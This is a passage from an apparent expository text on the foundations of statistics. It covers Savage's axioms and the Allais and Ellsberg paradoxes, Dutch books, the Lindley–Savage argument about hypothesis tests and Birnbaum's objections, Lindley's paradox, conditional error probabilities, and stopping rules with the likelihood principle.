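- **Fine divisions.** If the person prefers one act to another, they can divide the world into events so unlikely that changing either act on any one of them leaves the preference intact.
- **Bounds.** If every possible consequence of an act is at least as good as some other act, then so is the act as a whole. The same holds with "at least as bad".

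The sure-thing axiom is the most disputed of Savage's axioms. He motivates it with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win. Savage concludes that the businessman should buy it even though he does not know who will win.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that tests this axiom. Savage presents them as a lottery with 100 tickets, with prizes in units of $100,000:

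| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because it makes $500,000 certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3 because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. But the axiom rules out this pair of preferences. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do gambles 3 and 4. On the other 11 tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 pays the same as gamble 4.

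Savage was drawn to the usual answers himself, but after drawing up the table he changed his mind and preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4. He compared himself to a man who is tempted to add a $93.85 radio to the price of a new car, then realizes that he would never pay that much for one if he already owned the car. He used the axioms as he used logic, to check his own decisions, and accepted that anyone who kept the usual preferences after careful thought would have to abandon or modify the sure-thing principle. The principle's authority therefore depends on people agreeing with it on reflection, which Allais did not.

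### The theorem

Savage defines event A as more probable than event B for a person if they would rather stake a prize on A than on B. His axioms ensure that these comparisons are consistent, and the person can turn them into numbers using a coin they consider fair. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally probable sequences. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on a set of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain, has a probability of rain between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses narrow the range.

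Savage then derives utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, in which the worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility of any other consequence is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble that gives the best consequence with probability p and the worst otherwise.

The representation theorem states that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a probability distribution P over states and a utility function U such that the person prefers act f to act g exactly when

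E_P[U(f)] > E_P[U(g)].

The probability P is unique, and the utility U is unique except for its zero and unit. The person's preferences between acts whose outcomes differ only if some event occurs determine the probabilities conditional on that event, so the person's plans for each possible dataset follow Bayes' theorem.

Unlike the priors in Wald's theorem, this single P covers all of the person's decisions. The axioms guarantee only that P is finitely additive. They also imply that utility is bounded, which Savage and Peter Fishburn noticed only after the first edition. Squared error on the whole line, the loss in the normal-mean problems, is unbounded, so the theory covers it only as an approximation.

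### Bets that lose for certain

A simpler argument for the same conclusion uses money. Suppose someone will buy or sell, at their stated price, a ticket that pays $1 if an event occurs. If they price rain at $0.60 and no rain at $0.50, an opponent can sell them both tickets for $1.10 and pay back $1 whatever the weather. If the two prices add up to less than $1, the opponent buys both instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a *Dutch book*. De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who called an incoherent person "a perpetual money-making machine". Prices that follow the rules of probability prevent a Dutch book, because every bet then has an expected gain of zero under those probabilities.

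Savage preferred his own argument because the betting argument assumes either that stakes are tiny or that each extra dollar is worth the same. It also assumes that a person has one price at which they will take either side. Someone who buys a ticket on rain only below $0.25 and sells one only above $0.35 is safe from the opponent but has no single probability of rain. Savage's ordering axiom excludes this person too, since it requires a definite ranking of every pair of acts. He admitted that he could only roughly determine his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat.

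If statisticians accepted the Dutch book argument, they would have to give θ a probability distribution, but they would still need a loss function from elsewhere. Savage's argument would give them both the distribution and the loss function. Neither argument selects a particular prior. De Finetti did not mind this, because he thought that all probabilities are opinions and that enough data brings different opinions close together.

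De Finetti also observes that decisions that are each admissible can be inadmissible in combination if they are based on incompatible opinions. The lamp manufacturer who withholds a batch when at least 12% of the sample is defective makes such decisions. Suppose two warehouses hold lamps from one production run, so that both batches are good or both are bad, and the manufacturer tests 25 lamps from one and 250 from the other. The 12% rule gives cutoffs of 3 and 30 defectives. Lowering the 30 to 29 and, in a random tenth of cases, raising the 3 to 4 would reduce the expected number of errors by 0.006 if the run is good and by 0.033 if it is bad. This improvement is possible only because the two cutoffs imply different priors.

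### Savage's change of aim

Savage set out to justify frequentist methods, not replace them. Giocoli traces this plan to a 1949 talk in which Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, proposed unifying Wald's theory with de Finetti's personal probabilities. The first seven chapters of Savage's 1954 book contain the theory of preference, and the rest was meant to show that established methods of testing and estimation make sense when probability is personal. To connect the theory to these methods, Savage reinterpreted minimax as a compromise within a group whose members have different probabilities. He hoped to replace minimax later with expected utility.

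Savage's plan to justify frequentist methods failed. By 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". In the preface to the 1972 edition he conceded that the book examines one frequentist method after another without finding the promised justification, and joked that "Freud alone could explain" how the promise survived so many revisions. By then he considered minimax rules and most significance tests ill-founded, and used coherence as an argument against such tests. He had also come to respect the frequentists' emphasis on admissibility, which he thought led almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

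Economists still adopted the theory of preference. Giocoli tentatively suggests that they adopted it because they already equated rationality with consistency, and that the postwar transformation of American business schools helped. Savage began by wanting the methods of the two statistical schools to agree, so his failure is evidence that the conflict between them is real.

### Small worlds

Taken literally, the theory requires each person to make a single decision, choosing a plan for their whole life that covers every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In practice people consider a *small world*, such as a choice between a sedan, a convertible and $1,000. But owning a convertible is not a final consequence, because its value depends on later events, such as whether the owner gets a holiday somewhere warm.

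Probabilities derived from preferences can be distorted when the value of a prize depends on which state occurs. Suppose the prizes in a series of bets are days with a convertible, and each day is worth three times as much in a dry summer as in a wet one. Someone who thinks the two kinds of summer equally likely will bet as if a dry summer had a probability of 75%. Savage constructs a mathematical example in which preferences satisfy all seven axioms within the small world but yield the wrong probabilities. He thought the danger remote, but could not give a usable test for it. A prior inferred from someone's choices may therefore reflect their values as well as their beliefs, which would mislead a statistician who reuses it with a different loss.

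### Le Cam's objections

Le Cam, who helped extend Wald's theorem, admired Savage's theorem as mathematics but thought the theory too simple for science. One of his complaints was that it does not distinguish experiments from mere experiences. Suppose a colleague reports a distribution for a coin's θ that is proportional to θ¹⁰⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰. It may come from 200 tosses or from an opinion formed without any. A Bayesian can report the prior and the data separately, but Le Cam answered that this gives up the approach's simplicity and concedes that a probability distribution does not contain all the relevant evidence.

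Lecam also complains that the theory does not cover how to build models. It starts from a complete list of states, but a scientist who asks whether a virus or a mutation causes a cancer has only some theories, and the right one may be missing. Lecam acknowledges that Neyman and Wald's theory does not help here either. He considers this less serious because their theory is meant only to evaluate procedures within a stated experiment, and the rest is left to common sense.

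Another objection is that one number has to represent very different kinds of uncertainty. Someone may assign a probability of one half to a fair coin landing heads, and also to the Greek mathematician Eudoxus having had bigger feet than Euclid, which nobody knows anything about.

### Ellsberg's urn and sets of priors

Daniel Ellsberg sharpened this last objection in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability distribution fits both choices, since red would have to be more probable than black and black more probable than red. The choices also violate the sure-thing axiom, because the bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

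Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 which rule results from weakening the axiom to allow for this. In their framework the sure-thing principle becomes independence, which says that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change which of the two is preferred. In the urn, a coin toss that decides between betting on black and betting on yellow wins with probability 1/3, whatever the proportions. Someone indifferent between black and yellow may therefore prefer the mixture to either, which independence forbids. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the third option has the same consequence in every state, and so cannot serve as a hedge. They add an axiom that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either, and keep the ordering axiom and some standard technical conditions.

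Under these axioms the person has a set of priors and values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. This follows because the axioms make an act's value a concave function of its utilities in the different states, and the function's form does not depend on the choice of zero and unit. Such a function is the minimum of the planes that touch it from above, and the slopes of each plane are non-negative and add up to one, so they form a prior. In the urn, the natural set gives red a probability of 1/3 and black any probability from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chances of winning are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, but 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", which matches the common choices.

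With a single prior in the set, this is Savage's rule. With every possible prior, the worst average risk is the highest point of the risk function, so the rule is minimax. The earlier example of 16 coin tosses shows the steps between them. The table gives each estimate's highest average risk over three sets of priors for θ:

| Set of priors | X/16 | (X + 1)/18 | (X + 2)/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 0.1 | 0.0029 | 0.0048 | 0.0100 |
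| That prior and the uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.0104 | 0.0093 | 0.0100 |
| All priors | 0.0156 | 0.0123 | 0.0100 |

Each estimate is the best of the three for one of the sets. The two schools are therefore the ends of a single scale, but the person still has to decide how large a set to use, and the data do not determine that.

### Decisions in stages

The strongest defence of independence asks what happens when a decision unfolds over time. Wakker (1999), in *Justifying Bayesianism by Dynamic Decision Principles*, reviews this argument, which the philosopher Arthur Burks published in 1977 and the economist Peter Hammond found independently in 1988. Wakker adapts Allais's example into five versions of one choice:

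1. A box holds one card, numbered from 1 to 11. You can take $10 million, or take $50 million unless the card is number 11.
2. The card came from a pack of 100, and you would have received nothing if it had been above 11. You have learned that it was not, and you choose now.
3. You have to announce your choice one minute before the draw.
4. The situation is the same, but a diagram presents it as an initial choice between two lotteries.
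5. You learn the card's number at once, so the choice is between an 11% chance of $10 million and a 10% chance of $50 million.

Of 26 people, mostly econometricians, 18 chose the $10 million in version 1 and the chance of $50 million in version 5. They must have switched somewhere in between, and a switch at any step violates a principle. Switching between versions 1 and 2 violates *forgone-event independence*, the principle that events which can no longer happen should not matter. Switching between 2 and 3 violates *dynamic consistency*, the principle that the best choice does not depend on when one makes it. Someone who switches between 3 and 4 must be influenced by how the problem is described, and someone who switches between 4 and 5 must be influenced by the number of stages in which the uncertainty resolves.

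Theorists who reject expected utility disagree about which principle to drop, and each option has a drawback. Suppose someone applies the worst-case rule to a bet on Ellsberg's urn in which yellow always wins and they must name red or black as a second winning colour. They plan to name black. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow and update every prior in the set, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and that of black between 0 and 2/3, so they switch to red. Anyone who foresaw the switch would pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow. They could stick to the plan instead, but then their choice would depend on an outcome they know is no longer possible.

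Wakker shows that Neyman and Pearson's tests belong with this last option. Suppose an observation is normal with variance 1, and one tests whether its mean is zero or positive with α = 5%. The best test rejects zero when the observation exceeds 1.65. If the instrument instead fails half the time and then shows 0, one can reject above 1.28, which gives an α of 10% when the instrument works and 5% overall. This detects a positive mean more often than rejecting above 1.65, so it is the better test under their theory. When the instrument works and shows 1.5, one therefore rejects zero only because the instrument could have failed.

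A frequentist can avoid this by calculating error rates only for working instruments, which Lecam says the classical theory allows, but the test then detects fewer real effects. Wakker finds all the principles compelling and concludes in favour of Bayes. But this argument, like the complete class argument, assumes that the person can rank all the options.

### Coherent and wrong

Le Cam compares assigning personal probabilities to the way a shopkeeper might judge the weight of goods by lifting them. If the shopkeeper's comparisons are consistent, they determine a weight for every item, but those weights can still be inaccurate, so a shopkeeper who had a scale would use it.

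For example, suppose a Bayesian has a prior for a coin equivalent to having seen 500 heads and 500 tails, and the coin's true θ is 0.1. After 16 tosses, the estimate's risk is 0.155, about 28 times that of X/16. After 1,000 tosses with 100 heads, the posterior mean is 0.30, and the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.32. The Bayesian still satisfies every axiom, no opponent can make a Dutch book against them, and their estimate is admissible.

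Most Bayesians would discard such a prior on seeing the data, since it made 100 heads in 1,000 tosses almost impossible. Discarding it is sensible, but it is not conditioning on the data, which is the only way the axioms provide to change one's mind. More tosses would also help, as de Finetti expected. After 100,000 tosses with 10,000 heads, the posterior mean would be 0.104. But Savage pointed out that for any amount of data fixed in advance, some pairs of reasonable-looking opinions will still disagree.

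Using a set of priors gives partial protection. If someone also keeps the uniform prior, the two posterior means after the 1,000 tosses are 0.10 and 0.30, and a gap that wide shows that the prior matters. The gap appears only because the set included a prior that was not badly wrong.

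## Hypothesis tests and the Lindley–Savage argument

Savage's axioms require a person to rank every conceivable act, a strong demand on someone who only wants to test a hypothesis. Lindley and Savage also had a shorter argument, aimed at people who use Neyman and Pearson's tests. Such a test compares a *null hypothesis*, for example that a drug has no effect, with an alternative. It has two error probabilities: α, the probability of rejecting a true null, and β, the probability of keeping a false one. Neyman and Pearson showed that, for any given α, the test with the smallest β rejects the null when the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null exceeds a cutoff.

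The Neyman–Pearson theory leaves the cutoff to the user. In an example from Birnbaum, the best tests include ones with error probabilities (α, β) of (0.01, 0.05), (0.02, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.01), and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. Lindley and Savage argued that anyone who makes such choices consistently is in effect a Bayesian.

### Straight and parallel lines

Birnbaum rejects the argument but writes it out as a formal proof in an appendix. As with the lamps, each test is a point, with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical. The proof needs two assumptions about a person's preferences between these points.

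The first is that the person finds some pair of different tests equally good. Everyone prefers (0, 0) to (0, 0.1), and (0, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1). The preference must therefore switch somewhere on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1). Unless it switches without passing through indifference, the person finds some test on the diagonal exactly as good as (0, 0.1). Suppose that test is (0.03, 0.03).

The second assumption is the independence axiom applied to tests. If a person is indifferent between tests P and P′, they are also indifferent between a coin toss that gives P or a third test R and one that gives P′ or R.

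Mixing with R moves P and P′ the same fraction of the way towards R. The two new points therefore lie on a line parallel to the one through P and P′, and the person is indifferent between them too. One can reach every point of the square by varying R and the bias of the coin. Mixing P with P′ shows the person is also indifferent between all points on the segment joining them. The lines that connect equally good tests are therefore straight and parallel.

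From (0, 0.1) to (0.03, 0.03), β falls by 0.07 while α rises by 0.03, so every line has a slope of −7/3. A Bayesian has lines of the same kind, whose slope is minus the product of the prior odds of the null and the loss ratio (the loss from a false rejection divided by the loss from a false acceptance). The same product set the lamp manufacturer's cutoff. Someone who finds (0, 0.1) and (0.03, 0.03) equally good therefore acts like a Bayesian for whom this product is 7/3, and the best test for this person always rejects when the likelihood ratio exceeds 7/3. In a lecture published in 1962, Savage told users of such tests that each of them was "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not."

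### Always testing at 5%

Many researchers choose α = 5% whatever the experiment. This breaks the second assumption, and the cost shows up in the error rates themselves.

Suppose a treatment either has no effect or has an effect of known size. Chance decides, with equal probability, whether a researcher can run a small trial or one with 16 times as many patients. In either trial the test statistic is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0 if the treatment does nothing. If the treatment works, the mean is 1 in the small trial and 4 in the large one. The table compares testing at 5% in both trials with using a single likelihood-ratio cutoff for both:

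| Rule | Small trial: α, β | Large trial: α, β | Average α | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in each trial | 0.050, 0.740 | 0.050, 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.375 |
| Likelihood ratio above 2.37 | 0.087, 0.641 | 0.013, 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.339 |
| Likelihood ratio above 2.46 | 0.081, 0.655 | 0.013, 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.347 |

The second rule has the same average α as the first and a lower average β. The third has a lower average α and a lower average β, so it dominates testing at 5%. This comparison uses no prior on the hypotheses.

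The improvement is possible because a result at the 5% threshold is different evidence in each trial. A just-significant statistic of 1.645 has a likelihood ratio, alternative to null, of 3.1 in the small trial but only 0.24 in the large one. In the large trial, the researcher therefore rejects the null on data that are about four times as probable under the null as under the alternative. Raising α by 0.01 in the small trial lowers β there by about 0.03, while lowering α by 0.01 in the large trial raises β there by only about 0.003.

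A single experiment can show the same fault. In *Testing Fisher, Neyman, Pearson, and Bayes*, Christensen describes an observation with four possible outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.980, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.010 under the null, and 0.098, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.900 under the alternative. The best test with α = 2% rejects the null after outcomes 2, 3 or 4, although outcomes 2 and 3 are each five times as probable under the null as under the alternative. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of the null after either of those two outcomes is 0.83.

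### From error rates to a sure loss

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, connect this problem with the Dutch book. When a researcher prefers one test to another, they treat the difference between the tests' risks as a bet the researcher would accept. For the third rule in the table, with a stake of $1,000 per unit of risk, preferring the 5% test in the small trial amounts to a bet that wins $31 if the null is true and loses $85 if it is false. In the large trial, the same preference amounts to a bet that loses $37 if the null is true and wins $29 if it is false. Together the two bets lose $6 if the null is true and $56 if it is false. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prove that a combination of bets with a sure loss exists whenever someone's tests are not Bayes rules for a common prior.

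Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, doubts that this theorem should persuade a scientist who is not already a Bayesian. The theorem multiplies each bet by a number chosen to produce the loss. A bookmaker can sell 2.7 units of a bet, but a scientist cannot perform a test 2.7 times and learns nothing from repeating it on the same data. One could read each number as the probability of running that test, but the argument would then rely on disputed principles about experiments chosen at random. Malinsky also notes that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane wanted to measure how incoherent a procedure is and never claimed that their result should persuade scientists to become Bayesians.

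He thinks a simpler point still holds, and the two trials illustrate it. Frequentists already reject dominated tests. If they apply the same standard to the total risk over several experiments, they cannot keep α at 5% for every sample size. To lower the total risk, α has to fall as the sample grows.

Malinsky's main example is particle physics. Journals in that field generally publish a claim to have observed a new particle only if the data reject the null at a level of about 3 in 10 million, however much data the experiment has collected. He thinks physicists could do better by tying the level to the amount of data, without stating a probability for any hypothesis.

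A frequentist can still refuse to add risks across experiments, just as one can refuse to add errors across means in Stein's problem. A regulator who has promised to keep the chance of approving a useless drug at or below 5% in every trial cannot accept 8.1% in the small trial in exchange for 1.3% in the large one. But a scientist who uses 5% by convention usually has no such reason to limit the error rate in each experiment.

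### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum accepts that the Lindley–Savage argument works for the lamp manufacturer, who decides *to* withhold a batch. He calls this the *behavioral* reading of a decision. A geneticist who rejects the hypothesis that two genes are unlinked is deciding *that* the evidence against it is strong. On this *evidential* reading, the result of a test is "reject, with these values of α and β", not just "reject". Birnbaum argues that scientists have always read tests this way. In notes from 1974, Egon Pearson agreed that his own outlook in the 1920s and 1930s had been evidential, and regretted that people had concentrated so much on the behavioral reading.

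Suppose geneticists have strong evidence for the location of every gene in a system except one, which lies on either chromosome 1 or chromosome 2. Birnbaum would be indifferent between a test with error probabilities (0.1, 0) and one with (0, 0.1), since the situation is symmetric. But he would prefer (0.05, 0.05) to both, because it is sure to give him strong evidence one way or the other, while each of the other two may give him only weak evidence. Since (0.05, 0.05) is an equal mixture of the other two, this preference contradicts the second assumption.

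In other investigations he would have the opposite preference. If the evidence for all the other genes is conclusive, he would rather take a chance on completing the map with conclusive evidence than settle for merely strong evidence.

A Bayesian can have both preferences too. Suppose a Bayesian with even prior odds wants to be at least 95% sure where the gene lies and learns only the test's verdict. After the (0.05, 0.05) test, the probability of the favoured hypothesis is 95% whatever the verdict. The (0.1, 0) test gives certainty 45% of the time, but otherwise leaves a probability of 91%, which is not enough. This Bayesian also prefers the midpoint, because they value their state of knowledge after the test, and α and β are not expected losses for them. Birnbaum's example therefore refutes the step from error rates to a prior, but it is not an argument against priors.

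### The replies of 1977

*The Distinction between Inference and Decision* (Lindley, 1977), one of several replies printed in the same issue of *Synthese*, argues that a pair of error rates cannot express the strength of evidence. Suppose an observation is uniform between 0 and 1 under the first hypothesis and uniform between 0.9 and 1.9 under the second. Rejecting the first hypothesis above 0.95 gives errors of (0.05, 0.05), a pair Birnbaum values as a guarantee of strong evidence. The test gives the same result for observations of 0.99 and 1.01, although 0.99 is equally probable under both hypotheses and so is no evidence at all, while 1.01 is impossible under the first and settles the question.

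He also constructs a case in which Birnbaum would have to value an irrelevant coin toss. An observation can be 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0 under one hypothesis and 0, 0.1 and 0.9 under the other. Rejecting the first hypothesis after a 1 gives error probabilities of (0.1, 0), and accepting it gives (0, 0.1). Tossing a coin to decide after a 1 gives (0.05, 0.05), which Birnbaum prefers. Yet under all three rules the observation is conclusive 90% of the time and uninformative 10% of the time.

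Pratt (1977), in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'*, applies the same criticism to one of Birnbaum's own examples. Birnbaum counts a rejection with error probabilities of 0.06 and 0.08 as strong evidence. Pratt considers a normal observation with variance 1 and a mean of 0 or 2.96. An observation of 1.555 falls on the boundary of a test with these error probabilities, but it is close to halfway between the two means, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. If Birnbaum fixes the error probabilities in advance, his readers can conclude from a rejection only that the ratio was at least 1.25. Pratt concludes more generally that a result just significant at a given α is weaker evidence against the null the more powerful the test is.

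Pratt also questions what basis Birnbaum has left for defending the tests. Lindley and Savage used Neyman and Pearson's own formulation of the problem. If that formulation doesn't describe science, Lindley and Savage's argument no longer applies to scientific testing, but neither does Neyman and Pearson's justification of the tests. This seems right about optimality. The error rates are still correct measures of how often a test goes wrong, whether or not anyone can say why a scientist should minimize them. Birnbaum called the choice between tests ad hoc and doubted that a precise theory of his evidential reading was possible.

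In *The Analogy between Decision and Inference* (1977), the geneticist and statistician Cedric Smith called the Lindley–Savage argument a kind of missionary effort, meant to show followers of Neyman and Pearson that they already agreed with Savage at heart. He considered it irrelevant to the case for Bayes, and Lindley agreed. Lindley thought the argument begs the question by starting from error rates, and that the general axioms of coherence are a better foundation.

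Smith offers a different argument, which applies to conclusions as well as actions and needs no coin tosses. The two trials can illustrate it. Suppose that 1,000 small trials give a statistic of 1.6, 1,000 large trials give 1.7, and the treatment works in half of the cases researchers study. The likelihood ratios for an effect against the null are 3.0 and 0.30, so the null is true in about 250 of the small trials and 770 of the large ones. Testing at 5% keeps the null in the small trials and rejects it in the large ones, which is right in about 480 of the 2,000 cases. Rejecting the null in the small trials and keeping it in the large ones would be right in about 1,520.

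The swap is an improvement whatever share of the treatments work, because the null is true more often in the group with the lower likelihood ratio. Anyone who wants conclusions to agree with the truth should therefore order results by the likelihood ratio. Smith presents this as a preliminary argument. It assumes that similar problems recur and that further work could eventually show which hypothesis was true, and it does not determine the cutoff.

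Kyburg (1977), in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, is closer to Birnbaum. He holds that the Lindley–Savage argument works if the axes measure expected losses, because expected losses can always be averaged. Birnbaum's example shows that error rates in science do not measure losses in that sense. Kyburg imagines an insect that can breed only once, and two pure strains to cross it with. One cross has error rates of (0, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0). Tossing a coin to choose the strain gives average error rates of (0.05, 0.05), but a researcher who knows which cross took place still has a chance of a conclusive result. A third strain that gives (0.05, 0.05) directly offers no such chance, so its scientific value differs from that of the coin toss even though the error rates are the same.

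He also proposes a weaker version of the conclusion for decisions. Prior evidence may limit the probability of a hypothesis to an interval rather than fix a single number. The indifference lines can then have any slope within a range, which rules out some tests but allows others. *Difficulties of the Lindley-Savage argument* (Runnalls, 1978) returned to the subject in the same journal a year later.

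Birnbaum was right that a scientist can rationally reject the second assumption. But his opponents' examples show that a scientist who wants to report evidence should not report a fixed α and β, because results with very different likelihood ratios get the same α and β.

### Lindley's paradox

The conflict between statistical significance and evidence grows with sample size. Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) showed that for any significance level and any positive prior probability of the null, a large enough sample can produce a result that is significant at that level while the null has a high posterior probability. For example, a result can be significant at 5% while the posterior probability of the null is 95%.

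Suppose n observations have variance 1 and an unknown mean. The null hypothesis is that the mean is exactly zero, and it has a prior probability of one half. If the null is false, the prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the null, the sample mean has variance 1/n. Under the alternative, averaged over the prior, it has variance 1 + 1/n. If the sample mean is z standard errors from zero, the ratio of the two densities gives the posterior odds of the null:

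√(n + 1) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)).

The table uses z = 1.96, which is just significant at 5% in a two-sided test. The last column gives the significance level at which the posterior probability of the null would be exactly one half, which is where a Bayesian who thinks both errors equally costly would put the cutoff:

| Observations | Posterior probability of the null at z = 1.96 | Level for an even posterior |
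|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.24% |

With 10,000 observations, the sample mean is 0.0196, which is 1.96 standard errors from zero but 98 standard errors from a mean of 1. It is also very far from most other values the alternative allows, so the data are improbable under the null but even more improbable under nearly all the alternatives.

The result depends on the prior in two ways. First, the null must have a positive probability of being exactly true. Without this point mass, the same normal prior gives a 95% credible interval almost identical to the confidence interval of 0 to 0.039. Lindley defended the point mass with an example from genetics, where the linkage parameter equals exactly one half for two genes on different chromosomes. When there are many chromosomes, two genes are most likely to be unlinked in this way. He conceded that tests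 of an approximate null, such as a treatment having little or no effect, may be more common.

Second, the posterior probability of the null depends heavily on the width of the prior under the alternative. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 has the same effect as multiplying the number of observations by 100, so with 100 observations the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.94. Lindley used a uniform prior on an interval one standard deviation wide and got 0.16, 0.37 and 0.85 for the three sample sizes. A wide prior has little effect on estimates, but in a test, a Bayesian who keeps widening the prior to seem neutral will end up accepting the null whatever the data.

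Some of the conflict remains for any prior and any sample size. In *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, Berger and Sellke (1987) compare posterior probabilities with *P values*. A P value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. At z = 1.96, it is 0.05. They call P values and evidence irreconcilable in their subtitle.

For a result at z = 1.96, the evidence against the null is strongest when the alternative puts all its probability on the observed mean. The likelihood ratio is then e^(1.92), or about 6.8, so with even prior odds the posterior probability of the null is still 0.13. If the prior under the alternative is symmetric about zero and does not increase away from it, the posterior probability of the null is at least 0.29. Reading a P value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the null is true therefore greatly understates that probability under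 any of these priors.

### Error probabilities that depend on the data

A frequentist can answer much of this criticism with tests, developed by James Berger and several co-authors, that report different error probabilities for strong and weak results. In the large trial, the statistic has mean 0 or 4. If we reject the null above 2, the usual error rates are α = β = 2.3%, whether the observed statistic is 2.1 or 6.

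Now group each possible result with its mirror image around 2. An observation of 2.5 belongs with 1.5, and 3.5 belongs with 0.5. If the null is true and the result is one of the pair 1.5 and 2.5, the probability that it is 2.5, and so leads to a false rejection, is

1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12.

For the pair 0.5 and 3.5, the probability is 0.0025. The test reports these probabilities instead of 2.3%. They are ordinary frequencies, because when the null is true and the result is either 1.5 or 2.5, about 12% of uses of the test end in a false rejection.

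The conditional error probabilities are also posterior probabilities. At 2.5 the likelihood ratio is e², so with even prior odds the posterior probability of the null is 1/(1 + e²), the same as the conditional error probability. The two are equal because the density at 2.5 under the alternative equals the density at 1.5, its mirror image, under the null. When the hypotheses are not mirror images, the test pairs results by their tail probabilities, and the equality still holds.

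In Lindley's example of the two uniform distributions, this test gives an error probability of one half after an observation of 0.99 and zero after 1.01. It therefore provides the guarantee over repeated use that Birnbaum wanted and also distinguishes worthless from conclusive evidence, which his fixed pair of error rates could not do.

The agreement holds only if the frequentist accepts this way of grouping results and the Bayesian accepts even prior odds. Other groupings give different error probabilities. When the hypotheses are not symmetric, some results near the boundary would lead to a verdict with a reported error probability above one half, and Berger's tests give no verdict in those cases.

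If the alternative covers many effect sizes, the test also needs a weighting of those sizes, which is in effect a prior. The reported probability of a false rejection is still exact, because the null specifies a single distribution, but the probability of a false acceptance is an average over the weighting. With the unit normal weighting and 10,000 observations, a result 1.96 standard errors from the null leads to keeping the null under this frequentist test, with a reported error probability of 6%. This agrees with the Bayesian result in Lindley's paradox.

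## Stopping rules and the likelihood principle

A researcher tosses a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and asks whether the coin favours heads. A Bayesian with a prior can answer immediately, but a frequentist first needs to know why the tossing stopped.

Suppose the researcher planned 12 tosses. The one-sided P value is then the probability that a fair coin gives 9 or more heads in 12 tosses,

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096 ≈ 0.073.

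Now suppose the researcher planned to stop at the third tail. The results at least as favourable to heads are those that take 12 or more tosses, which happens if the first 11 tosses include at most 2 tails. For a fair coin, the probability of this is

(1 + 11 + 55)/2048 ≈ 0.033.

A test at the 5% level therefore rejects the hypothesis of a fair coin under the second plan but not under the first. The unbiased estimate of the chance of tails also changes, from 3/12 under the first plan to 2/11 under the second.

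### The likelihood principle

The probability of the reported result is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. This probability, treated as a function of θ with the data held fixed, is the *likelihood function*. The first likelihood function is four times the second for every θ. According to the *likelihood principle*, two results with proportional likelihood functions for the same parameter support the same conclusions about it.

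Bayesian inference obeys the principle because the factor of 4 cancels. It multiplies both p(x | θ) and m(x), the average of p(x | θ) over the prior, so the posterior is the same under either plan. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the chance of heads is ½ or less is 4.6%. Rougier proves that the choice of plan doesn't affect decisions either, since a Bayes rule minimizes expected loss under the posterior. The same cancellation makes the stopping rule irrelevant whenever the decision to stop depends only on the data seen so far.

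Error rates cannot satisfy the likelihood principle because they depend on results that did not occur, and the two plans allow different results. For example, ten heads and two tails could have occurred under the first plan but not under the second.

Rougier adds that admissible rules obey the principle, because Wald's theorem makes them Bayes rules. This argument requires the same prior in both experiments, and admissibility in each one does not guarantee that. Some Bayesians also violate the principle by using the Jeffreys prior, which depends on the design of the experiment. After 9 heads and 3 tails, the posterior mean of the probability of heads is 0.731 if the researcher planned 12 tosses and 0.760 if the researcher planned to stop at the third tail.

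### Birnbaum's derivation

In 1962 Birnbaum, who later defended error probabilities, derived the likelihood principle without priors from two principles that many frequentists accept. His derivation gives frequentists a reason not to dismiss the likelihood principle as a by-product of using priors.

The first is *sufficiency*. A summary of the data is sufficient if, once its value is known, the remaining details have the same distribution for every θ. If two results of the same experiment give the same value of a sufficient summary, they should lead to the same conclusion.

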